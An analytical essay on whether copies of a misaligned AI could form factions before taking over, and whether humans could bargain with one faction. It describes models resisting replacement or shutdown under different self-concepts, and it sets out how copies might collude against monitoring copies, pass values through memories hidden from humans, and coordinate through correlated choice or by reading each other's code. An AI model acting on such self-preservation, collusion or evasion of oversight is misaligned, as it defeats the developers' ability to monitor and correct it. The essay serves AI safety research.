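# Factional splits inside a misaligned AI, and whether humans could use them

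## What a singleton is and what it would mean for one to split

A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making agency stands at the highest level and no rival can challenge it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with a single member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) says such an agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from outside or from within, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and how territory is allocated. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart would qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind.

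Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns an AI singleton, meaning an AI with its own aims that takes control of the world and keeps it. Writers mostly treat this AI as one actor, but a real system would run as many copies of one program, and later probably as newer models that the copies had helped to build. Those copies might come into conflict before any of them had secured control, and people might then be able to bargain with one group, ally with it or set it against the rest. Nobody has observed an AI trying to take over the world, so most of the argument is theoretical, and much of it depends on definitions.

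Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It can contain many agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, provided that top-level decisions are made in one place. He also allows for a singleton with no central office. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept the same values, those values and everyone who held them would together count as an agency in his sense. People tend to picture an AI with many copies in a similar way, with no copy commanding the others and all of them acting as one because they want the same thing.

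Taken strictly, Bostrom's definition leaves little room for a singleton to split, because a singleton must have the power to prevent internal threats. An AI whose copies can break into warring factions is at most on its way to becoming one, so it matters a great deal how far along it is.

### From takeover to consolidation

An AI is misaligned when its aims conflict with what its developers, or humanity at large, would want. A takeover happens when such an AI gains control of the world against people's will. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) describes the classic scenario, in which an AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI, rapidly improves itself, escapes onto the internet, secretly gathers influence and resources, and then attacks humanity to remove it as the dominant power on Earth.

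The AI in that story waits until it has what Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls a decisive strategic advantage. He defines this, in the wording that Sotala quotes, as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". The advantage needed changes over time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, *Decisive strategic advantage*, gives the example of a technology that could have won the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because it may require a position that no present or future attack could overturn. Sotala adds a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, for an AI that could cause a global catastrophe (he puts this at ten million deaths or more) whether or not it could go on to rule the world. A failed bid for power could reach that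 threshold, and so could a fight among AIs that none of them could win.

People disagree about whether any human group has ever held a decisive advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, the commenter Joshua Fox proposed two cases: the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, and the first year of the American atomic monopoly, when he thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and dominated the world. Other readers doubted both. Epidemics and many local allies had helped the Spaniards, and the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

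Grace's own reply on the atomic case is more relevant to copies of an AI. She wrote that the United States might have dominated the world that way, but that any small group within it would have struggled to do so. The advantage belonged to a whole country, and no one could have used it without the cooperation of a great many people.

An agent can also hold such an advantage and choose not to use it. Bostrom argues in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* that many things that restrain human powers would not restrain an artificial system, such as reluctance to stake everything on an even chance of doubling it. If he is right, an AI would wait less time to use its advantage than the United States did.

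Consolidation comes later still, when nobody else can dislodge the AI or coalition that holds control. A decisive advantage means only that an AI could win control. Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever after consolidation if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging. A split among the copies at that stage would probably be of little use to humans, because humans would hold nothing that either side needed.

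### Why one AI means many copies

A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model. Training produces a large file of numbers, called the weights, which many computers can load at once. Copies therefore share weights but may differ in memory, instructions and task. A successor is a later model that an earlier AI builds or trains to carry on its aims.

Training a model costs far more than running it, so a developer that can afford the training can usually afford to run a great many copies. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky uses this to argue that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and could have the upper hand "if they coordinated against us". In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model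 named Agent-3 in parallel. The forecast equates this workforce with 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed.

A takeover would need many processes. The kind Sotala describes would involve research, hacking, getting money, persuading people and defending computers in many places, and a single process could not do all of that, since much of it would happen at the same time. A takeover would probably also need successor models. In *AI 2027*, each generation of models helps to produce the next, and by the fourth generation the model is hostile to its makers, hides this by appearing to comply, and prepares to shape Agent-5.

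"One AI" can mean that all the copies run the same weights, or that they will act as one agent. An engineer with access to the computers could check the first, but the second is a prediction about the copies' behavior, and sharing weights does not establish it.

There are serious arguments for the prediction. *Superintelligence 5*, Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter on the forms that superintelligence might take, lists duplication among the advantages of digital minds. Their owners could copy them at will, so the minds could have goals well aligned with each other's, though not necessarily with ours. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) develops the idea for emulations, which are software models of human brains. Copies made from one saved state would begin with the same motives and loyalties. Billions of them could staff a military, a bureaucracy and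 a police force with no ideological differences, and Shulman concluded that this would make a singleton easier to form than people might otherwise expect.

But Shulman did not think copying was enough, because copies' values might change as their experiences diverged. He proposed deleting each copy after a short period of work and replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state. Each copy would accept this because it puts the group's aims above its own survival. The developers in *AI 2027* train Agent-3 on problems that a thousand copies must solve together, with a higher score for a more impressive joint result. Karnofsky simply makes coordination a condition. In all of these accounts, unity requires something besides common weights, whether regular replacement, training for teamwork or a reason to cooperate. Shulman's emulations would also inherit a human attachment to their own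 survival, which a language model may or may not have, so his worry about divergence does not automatically apply to language models.

### What counts as a faction

A faction is a group of copies or successors that act together for an aim that another group of the same origin opposes. A split is the state in which two or more factions exist and each would act against the others if doing so served its aim. Factions might therefore stay split for a long time while leaving each other alone, out of caution or because they had struck a bargain.

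Suppose two copies share an aim and disagree only about tactics. One wants to act against humans this month, and the other wants to wait for a better model. They are not factions as long as each would rather go along with the other's plan than wreck it. New evidence might end the disagreement, and a human who approached the patient copy would be talking to an opponent who preferred a later date. But if the patient copy becomes so sure that acting early would ruin everything that it and others who agree set out to sabotage the attempt, the definition applies. Stopping the attempt is now an aim in its own right, and the rest oppose it, even though both sides still want the same final outcome.

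A malfunctioning copy is not a faction. It might help humans by accident, for example by leaking the plan, repeating itself endlessly or deleting the wrong files, but it has no opposing aim that humans could appeal to, and no offer would get it to help again. A single copy that deliberately works against the rest does have such an aim, and perhaps a reason to deal with humans. It is not a group, but it could become one if it can start more copies of itself.

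AIs from different companies do not share an origin, so they are rivals rather than factions. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes such a scenario, in which OpenBrain has two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it. Sotala describes a grimmer one, "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many developers build misaligned prototypes. Each prototype reasons that another may be more capable, and they turn on humanity early despite poor odds because they expect worse odds later. AIs like these were never united, so humans could find them in conflict without any split having occurred.

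However, AIs with different owners can have the same origin. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, and a Chinese laboratory then starts running the same model as its American competitor. If the American and Chinese copies came to work for opposed aims, they would be factions despite having different owners, because they share an origin.

A quarrel that the copies stage to deceive humans is not a split, because neither side would act against the other even if it would gain by doing so. The apparent dissenters want what the others want, so people who give them money, computers or freedom are helping the whole group. Such a quarrel is hard to identify in practice because the definition depends on what the copies would do, while people can observe only what they have done so far. A staged quarrel and a real one could look the same as long as the copies had to give up little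 to keep up the performance.

Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* (2013) gives a clear fictional example of a singleton splitting. The ruler of an empire lives in many synchronised bodies, and two opposed parts of her single mind fight a covert war against each other.

### A thousand copies at one company

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one misaligned model, far fewer than the 200,000 in *AI 2027*. The copies share a hidden aim that the company did not intend and does not know about. Some write code, some run experiments and some help to train the next model, and each has its own task and its own memory. The shared aim is an assumption that favours unity at the outset. Any split would have to come from something else, such as the copies' separate memories, or from the aim itself, if it leads each copy to pursue something different.

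The copies cannot yet act without computers that humans run. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra uses "self-sufficient AI" to mean systems so well integrated with factories, mines, chip plants and robots that they need no human labour, mental or physical, to keep growing their own population. If a plague killed every human, such systems could maintain the power plants that run them and repair what broke. The 1,000 copies are far from self-sufficient. The company's staff can stop them by cutting the power, and can also wipe a copy's memory, retrain the model or give its work to a different one.

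This dependence gives humans leverage, meaning anything they hold that a faction wants or fears and cannot simply take. The leverage would shrink if some of the copies escaped to computers the company did not control, and almost none would be left by the time of consolidation.

The example raises the questions of whether the copies would split before consolidation and whether humans would be better off if they did. A split would not necessarily help humans. Two factions of 500 could divide the gains between themselves and leave people out, or they could fight and do enormous damage to everyone nearby. One copy that came forward with evidence might help humans a good deal without any split.

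## How copies of one AI could come to want different things

The thousand copies in the example start out with one hidden aim, but they may not be on the same side. Two runners who both think "I want to win this race" are rivals because each wants to be the one who wins. Copies of an AI could be rivals in this way from the start. They could also begin as allies and diverge later because of what they read, how somebody retrains them or what they come to believe. Some of these causes would produce a faction that humans could approach and that would still exist a week later. Others would produce only a single copy that diverges from the rest.

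### Goals about oneself

Suppose copies A and B run the same weights, and the company has room to keep only one of them running. If each wants its own run to continue, each prefers the outcome in which the other stops. Both have the same rule, "prefer outcomes in which I keep running", but "I" refers to a different process in each copy. A self-referring goal like this contains what philosophers call an indexical, a word such as "I" or "now" whose reference depends on who uses it and when.

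Now suppose A and B both want the Sahara covered in solar panels. Each would accept its own shutdown if the other were better placed to get the panels built. They might argue about methods, but neither would gain from the other's failure.

Training could produce self-referring goals because of the way it works. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's behaviour and strengthens whatever led to a high score, so a model might come to want the score itself, or something close to it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, by an organisation that studies how to use AIs safely even if they are misaligned, describes several versions. An AI might want a high reward on its current episode, meaning the set of actions that share one reward. It might want the developer to go on using it, even at the cost of reward. Or it might care only about the return on a single action, which is the reward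 that follows the action, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount, say 0.5. Suppose that in the first step of a two-step episode, the AI can either prepare, which earns nothing then and 4 at step two, or grab 3 at once and earn nothing at step two. Preparing gives the first action a return of 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, and grabbing gives it 3. An AI that cares only about the return on its present action will grab, although the whole episode then earns 3 instead of 4. Its interests at step one would conflict with its interests at step two. Redwood notes that this conflict disappears if a single reward arrives at the end of the episode, as is standard practice with language models.

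An episode can also cover the work of several copies. If the company scores the joint output of fifty copies, those fifty share a reward and so have a reason to help each other. They have no such reason to help another fifty that are scored separately, and the two teams would become factions once they competed for the same computers. Few other arrangements would turn selfish copies into groups so directly, and the company would create this one just by choosing how to assign scores.

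Copies with self-referring goals would have little reason to collude unless they shared scores. Suppose a company uses one copy to monitor another for sabotage. Redwood expects a monitor that cares only about its own episode to report an identical copy if it catches one, because staying silent gains it nothing and could reduce its reward. The monitor might not report an attack so subtle that the developers wouldn't recognise it, since the report would then earn no reward. The attacker might also convince the monitor that it will get its reward after the takeover. And a copy that wants the developer to keep using the model might stay quiet for fear that a scandal would end the model's deployment.

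It is unclear how often training would produce self-referring goals. Alex Meinke, commenting on the arguments for expecting them, pointed out that a model's early training on human text might just as well favour goals about something in the real world. But if copies do have self-referring goals, they conflict as soon as the second copy starts, and learning more about each other does not end the conflict. The result is mostly separate copies, each of which would have to strike bargains before it belonged to any group.

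### Different prompts, tasks and memories

A language model's behavior depends on the text in its context, which includes its instructions, its task and the record of what it has done so far. Two copies with the same weights but different contexts can therefore behave differently as soon as they start writing.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a model can give misaligned answers much more often to some prompts than to others. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, continuing its training on a small set of new examples. The examples were recipes, and a fifth of them were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The retrained model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. When the prompt was a remark about being bored on a fishing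 trip, the rate was 8.7%. In another experiment, a fifth of the examples contained insecure code. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to ordinary prompts less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt told it to format its answer as Python code.

Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt produces stray copies rather than a faction. The misbehaving copies have only a prompt in common, and the same weights behave normally once the prompt changes. If a few of the thousand copies dropped the hidden aim whenever they worked on fishing contracts, nobody could build an alliance with them.

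Memory can make a difference between copies last longer. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared how agents with no stored memories, neutral memories, or biased memories set the options of the tools they used. Biased memories led to worse settings in every model, while neutral memories had little effect. The agents were doing ordinary tasks, so the result shows that memory can bias an agent's choices, but not that it can give a copy a new aim.

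Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes one way copies of an AI could come to want different things. Suppose a copy occasionally concludes that the company treats AIs badly. It usually does little about this, but now and then it writes a note into a long-term memory that other copies read and humans cannot. Later copies take up the concern and add notes of their own. Values that include a wish for long-term influence would spread best this way, because a copy that holds them has a motive to pass them on. Redwood called the idea speculative and said it knew of no clear case. A later Redwood post, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, offers a partial one. For a period, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X, a strange persona that caught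 on without anything like a plan behind it.

If all thousand copies read the same memory, this kind of spread would lead them all to adopt the new value. A split would require groups of copies that could not read each other's notes. Redwood suggests giving copies several independent memory banks to limit the spread, which seems sensible but would also create such groups. Four hundred copies sharing one memory could develop a concern that the other six hundred had never come across. This would probably take weeks or months, and the four hundred would be a real faction until someone wiped their memory.

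### Retraining some of the copies

A company often has reason to change only some copies of an AI. It might fine-tune a version for one customer, or fix a fault in the version that writes code. An AI could also change other copies of itself. In Redwood's account of deployment-time spread, a copy that broke into the company's systems could rewrite the instructions that other copies receive, or tamper with the servers that run them by adding steering vectors, which are numbers that push a model's internal state in a chosen direction.

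Small changes can have unintended effects. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four models on examples of good behaviour increased their misbehaviour, mainly in the area the examples covered. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, gave misaligned responses in 31.2% of a privacy test after privacy training, compared with 13% of the same test after safety training. Repairs can also be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues took models that had learned to write insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests for misalignment but still misbehave when a prompt looked like code.

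Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, propose that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications if its developers rely on fixed, unreliable measures of alignment, even if they select for alignment at each step. They do not think this always holds. If they are even partly right, two versions of one model that went through different series of patches could end up with goals very different from each other's and from those the company intended.

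Retraining is the most likely of these causes to produce a lasting faction. It changes the weights, so every new copy started from the altered file has the same difference, and changing the prompt or memory doesn't remove it. It can also happen quickly, because a small adjustment takes far less time than training a new model. Suppose the company retrains 200 of the thousand copies and weakens the hidden aim in them. The other 800 would see those 200 as damaged allies and want to train them back. The 200 might object for the same reason the 800 would object to retraining by the company. The American and Chinese copies of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* could come to want different things in the same way if each laboratory kept training its own.

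### A successor with other aims

The copies that help train the next model may find that it wants different things than they do. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* gives reasons to doubt that successive misaligned models would have similar goals by default. Many different goals are compatible with good performance in training, so if each model's goals are effectively a separate draw from that range, two models' goals will probably differ. The company could make this more likely by deliberately changing the training data between models. Even models with similar goals can want different things if those goals refer to themselves. For example, after similar training, an old model and a new one might each want itself to keep running.

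A misaligned AI that builds a successor has reason to fear that the successor will not share its aims. The company that trained the AI failed to give it the intended aims, and the AI would have to do better in secret, with fewer chances to test the result. It may also have had little time to work out what it values, in which case it would not know what aims to give its successor.

This cause can create new splits only as often as companies develop new models. In the fictional story that opens Redwood's argument, nine months pass between the older misaligned model and the deployment of the newer one that leads to a takeover. The split would be deep, because nothing ties the two models to a common aim. But it could be brief, because companies retire old models, and a faction that isn't running cannot bargain with anyone. The split would matter most in the months when both models were running,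 and the newer side would usually be stronger by then.

### The same aim and different beliefs

Two copies can want the same future and still work against each other, as when a patient copy sabotages another's early takeover attempt. An example with invented numbers shows when this would happen.

Suppose copies A and B both want a takeover to succeed but disagree about when to attempt it. A thinks an attempt now has a 30% chance of success and waiting has a 10% chance, because it expects the company to replace them soon with a model that has other aims. B thinks an attempt now has a 5% chance and waiting has a 40% chance. If B can stop A only by reporting it, and B believes a report would make the company tighten its security and cut the later chance to 15%, B should still report A, because 15% is better than 5%.

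Copies might also disagree about whether to trust humans. An AI considering coming forward would have to judge whether people keep promises to AIs, and Redwood's post on deals lists evidence on both sides. Humans have sometimes been honest and generous in such dealings, but developers also train models on invented facts, and an AI might know that. A copy that had mostly seen humans act generously in its work could want to negotiate, while another that had just recognised a fake scenario in a test could refuse to deal with them.

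Disagreements like these can arise in minutes, as soon as one copy learns something the others do not know. Most would not last, because copies of one model start from the same assumptions and reason in the same way. When they pool their evidence, they should largely come to agree, unless each suspects that the other is lying or that humans have tampered with it. But even a brief disagreement can matter if one copy acts on it, since the company would still know what B had told it after the copies agreed again.

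Selfish copies have an extra reason to disagree about timing. In a footnote to the post on deployment-time spread, Redwood suggests that an AI whose goal concerns only its present task or run may accept a higher risk of getting caught, because it does not have the option to wait.

### What a copy takes itself to be

How much a self-referring goal divides copies of an AI depends on what each copy takes "I" to mean. A copy that takes it to mean the current run will see every other copy as someone else. A copy that takes it to mean the weights will see all copies with those weights as itself, but not a retrained version.

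Jan Kulveit argues in *The Pando Problem* that there may be no single correct answer to what counts as one individual AI. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Each trunk is an individual in that cutting it down leaves the others standing, and the grove is an individual in that it is one organism. A human's body, mind and motives go together, so people rarely have to ask which individual they mean. With an AI they may not go together, and Kulveit thinks researchers who assume a humanlike self will overestimate how stable an AI's goals are and may miss ways in which separate copies quietly act together.

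Developers have left the matter open too. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models define the assistant only as the participant the user talks to. Anthropic's rules describe Claude as a character that an underlying network produces, and treat the relation between the two as an open question.

Hao and Ho trained separate versions of each of five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues that defined "I" in one of five ways: as the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues said only what "I" refers to and when it ends, and contained no wishes or value judgments. When asked to choose in imagined situations, each version was, on average, more likely than before to refuse a change that would end whatever it had learned to call itself. Refusals rose by 52 percentage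 points for the running process and 45 for the weights, but only 8 for the goal. Resistance to other changes mostly fell.

They also asked how the models regarded an identical copy running elsewhere. The figures are averages over the five models, in percent.

| Meaning of "I" | Identical copy "is me" | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves a spare copy of itself |
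|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Model family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| Running process | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

A model that identifies with the running process hardly ever accepts replacement, even by an identical copy, so a thousand such copies would compete with each other for the company's computers. Copies that identified with the weights would readily give way to each other but treat a retrained version as an outsider, so the company's patches would determine the factions. A model that identified with its whole family could regard even its successor as itself. When the researchers let the models configure a successor, models without the added training told it to follow the human operator 96% of the time. Versions that identified with the family, the goal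 or the preferences configured it as a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of cases.

This evidence is limited because the models picked from a list of options in made-up situations and had no tools to act on their choices. The researchers also trained each version only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between training runs. And each version held a single idea of itself, whereas a split would require copies of one model to hold different ideas of themselves at the same time. That could happen if prompts or memories led some copies to think of themselves as runs and others as weights, but Hao and Ho did not test for it. A prompt could create such a difference immediately, while a lasting change would take a training run, and the kind of split would also depend on the route.

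### Would the differences survive reflection?

Someone could accept all of this and still think the divisions are shallow. Without their prompts and memories, the copies are the same model, so if they had time to think, they should notice that they agree on nearly everything. A copy might even decide that it is arbitrary to care more about its own run than about an identical one, and give up its selfishness, as some people argue themselves out of egoism. Redwood Research argued in a post about deals that an AI unsure of its own values must be less sure that other AIs will share them. A reader commented that such an AI might still believe that misaligned AIs' values all converge on reflection, as some humans believe of human values.

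An AI's doubt about where its own thinking will end up does not show that a copy's thinking will end up somewhere else. But this helps the AI only if it has grounds for believing that they will converge. If it merely hopes they will, relying on that would be a large risk.

Reflection also works best at correcting mistakes, and a self-referring goal need not involve one. A and B can know all the same things and still both want the last place on the server. To resolve the conflict, they would have to change what they want, which careful thought might or might not lead them to do. Long reflection could also make copies diverge. In the scenario that Clymer wrote with Westover and Khandelwal, an AI called Agent-0 sometimes thinks about moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values. Two copies that did this with different memories, after months of different work, could end up with values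 further apart than when they began.

The objection is strong against differences that come from prompts or unequal information. But reflection also takes time, and even a split that lasts one afternoon can be long enough for a copy to report a plot, which it can't undo. The objection is much weaker against goals each copy has about itself, and weaker still against differences that come from retraining or successor models, where the copies no longer run the same weights and have no common model to return to.

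| Cause | How fast it could act | Kind of split |
|---|---|---|
| Goals about oneself | As soon as a second copy starts | Lasting, but mostly single copies; teams if they share a reward |
| Different prompts or tasks | At once | Stray copies that revert when the prompt changes |
| Different memories | Weeks or months | Stray copies; a faction if one group shares a memory that others lack |
| Retraining some copies | One short training run | Lasting faction, with a clear line between versions |
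| Successor with other aims | Months, at the pace of new models | Deep split between generations, which ends if the older model is retired |
| Same aim, different beliefs | Minutes | Usually brief, but one copy may act before it ends |
| Different ideas of "I" | At once through a prompt; a training run for a lasting change | Every copy for itself, factions by version, or hardly any split |

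## Why copies might stay united

Copies that want different things can still act together, as rival companies do when each expects the other to keep a contract. Copies of one AI may find this easier than people do. They may reason so alike that each can predict the others, they might be able to read each other's code, and they could accept working arrangements that no human staff would tolerate. Each of these advantages counters some causes of division but not others.

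### When the other copy chooses as you do

Cooperation is easy to explain when copies share an aim, because each gains when the other does. It is harder to explain when each copy's goal is about itself. Suppose A and B run the same weights, and each one's only goal is to keep itself running as long as possible. Each has evidence that the other sabotaged some code, and the company asks both, separately and at the same time, whether they have anything to report. If both stay silent, each runs for three more days. If only one reports, the company runs the informer for five more days and shuts the other down at once. If both report, each runs for one more day.

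| Days for A, days for B | B stays silent | B reports A |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A reports B | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, yet each has a reason not to. Here the copies cooperate by keeping quiet, and the company benefits if they fail. A gets more by reporting, whatever B does. Reporting gets A five days instead of three if B is silent, and one day instead of none if B reports. B is in the same position, so both report and get one day each.

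But A knows that B is a copy of itself. Let p be the chance that B makes the same choice as A, whichever choice A makes. The expected number of days for A is then:

- Silence: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p
- Reporting: 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Silence is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, or p > 5/7, about 71%. If A is 90% sure that B will make the same choice, it expects 2.7 days from silence and 1.4 from reporting. At 60%, it expects 1.8 days from silence and 2.6 from reporting.

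The idea is much older than language models. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace it to Anatol Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. They quote J. V. Howard's comparison with two good students who do the same sum and necessarily get the same answer. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. He thought players should cooperate if they know that their minds work alike, but decision theorists disagree about this.

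Decision theorists also disagree about whether A should act on the calculation. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should pick the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. A's silence is evidence that B is silent too, so A uses p as above and keeps quiet once p passes 5/7. Under logical decision theories, an agent should choose as if it were setting the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning takes place. If A and B reason the same way about the same facts, they must reach the same answer, so A is choosing between three days each and one day each. When the copies are merely similar, only the similarity in their reasoning counts under these theories.

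Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its act brings about, and A's choice has no effect on B, which is running on another server. If B stays silent with probability q, whatever A does, then silence gives A 3q days on average and reporting gives it 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1. Reporting is better by q + 1 days whatever q is, so A reports, and so does B. A defender of causal decision theory would say that A can only lose by keeping quiet, since nothing it does will change B's answer. A critic would point out that pairs of copies that reason this way get one day each, while pairs that stay silent get three.

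A record of agreement isn't enough to meet the threshold, even for an evidential decision theorist. Suppose most copies keep quiet out of habit, so that B is silent 95% of the time when A is silent and 90% of the time when A reports. The two would usually agree, but A would still expect 4.6 days from reporting and only 2.85 from silence, because B's choice hardly depends on A's.

How closely the choices are linked would depend on how alike the copies are. A reader's comment under *AGIs as collectives*, an essay about groups of generally intelligent AIs, lists degrees of likeness, from copies identical in every bit, to copies with the same network but no memories in common, to a network and its retrained version, to systems of different designs. Even identical copies might choose differently, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues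 suggest that different prompts would weaken the link further.

The copies may also have different roles. If one copy monitors another and catches it in sabotage, the monitor can't reason that the saboteur will report too, because the saboteur has nobody to report. To find a reason to keep quiet, the monitor would have to ask what rule it would want every copy to follow before any of them knew its role. Some logical decision theorists think agents should reason like this, but a copy that follows evidential decision theory and already knows it is the monitor has much less reason to keep quiet.

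Training might not teach copies to cooperate on these grounds anyway. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) reports experiments in which agents that learned by best response, each switching to whatever scored best against the other's current behaviour, did not learn to cooperate. An earlier study by Hutter had the same result, although two learning methods in which agents account for their influence on each other's learning did lead to mutual cooperation.

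Correlated choice is still the best reply to the claim that copies with self-referring goals must be enemies. It works when both copies can gain from cooperating and are in much the same position. If the company will keep only one of them, there is no outcome that both prefer to fighting over the place, except perhaps a coin toss. Correlated choice also can't settle a disagreement over when to attempt a takeover, because a patient copy and an impatient one may reason in the same way but reach opposite conclusions from different evidence. With a retrained copy or a successor, p is a guess about how a different system will choose.

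### Reading each other's code

If a copy could read the other copy's program, it could see what the other will do and would not need to guess. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this possibility in his 2004 paper *Program equilibrium*. In his model, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then plays the game on its player's behalf. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing only their own program.

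The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. If A and B both submit CliqueBot, both keep quiet and get three days. If B submits any other program, A's program reports B, and B gets one day at most. This works even for players who follow causal decision theory, because the choice of program affects what the other program does. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) contrasts this with superrationality. CliqueBot can punish a player who submits something else, but Tennenholtz's setup doesn't imply that the other player would have submitted something else too.

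Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always report each other are also in equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone. In general, the equilibria include every outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure on its own, so the copies would still need some way to settle on a good one.

Exact matching also breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding one irrelevant comment to a copy of a program like CliqueBot makes the original defect against it. Barasz and colleagues compared a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". If the company retrained 200 of its thousand copies, a strict matching rule would make the other 800 defect against them, however small the change.

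Barasz and colleagues wanted something more robust, so they studied FairBot, a program that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it and cooperates only if it finds one. No other program can exploit FairBot as long as everything its proof system proves is true. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also has to assume this when it works through the result.

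Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to commit first. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's definition guarantees the condition, because if a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can therefore prove P, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. This also works when the two FairBots are written in different programming languages, and a version that searches only for proofs up to some length will cooperate with itself if the limit is high enough.

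FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could do better by defecting against them. PrudentBot requires a second proof, that the other program defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. If copies used a rule like this, they would exploit any copy that cooperated with everyone.

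Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". Their results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code, and the proof searches might take impossibly long.

Two copies of a neural network could check that they have the same weights by comparing a short fingerprint of the weights file, but a copy normally can't open its own file, let alone see which file another server has loaded. A matching fingerprint also wouldn't show that the copies have the same prompt or memories. The copies may not be able to rely on proofs either, since *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) warns that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

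A copy could instead simulate the other copy to see what it does. But if each simulates the other before acting, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld avoided this in 2019 with programs that have a small chance of acting without simulating the other, so the chain of simulations eventually stops. Copies that tried this would still need spare computing power and each other's full context.

Copies might be able to cooperate with less information. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives each program only a belief about which program it is facing. Similarly, an AI might know little more than that another AI comes from the same model family. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in simulated populations where programs that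 earned more became more common. The paper treats this cooperation as collusion and suggests that developers should control how much AIs can learn about each other. The players were programs in a formal model, so the experiments don't show how much two language models would need to know.

If copies could inspect each other thoroughly, those with self-referring goals could make deals and check that the others were keeping them. Copies that disagreed about the facts could compare what they had seen. Inspection would also expose a retrained copy or a successor with different goals, but the difference would remain, and the copies could use what they learned to split into sides.

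### Superorganisms and clans

Shulman used the word superorganism for a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He expected such groups to do well in a competitive economy because they would work more efficiently. A superorganism could save a worker's state when the worker was sharpest, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards, whereas a worker that cared about its own survival would prefer to escape. Competition would push wages down to the cost of running an emulation, so even a modest advantage could let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers.

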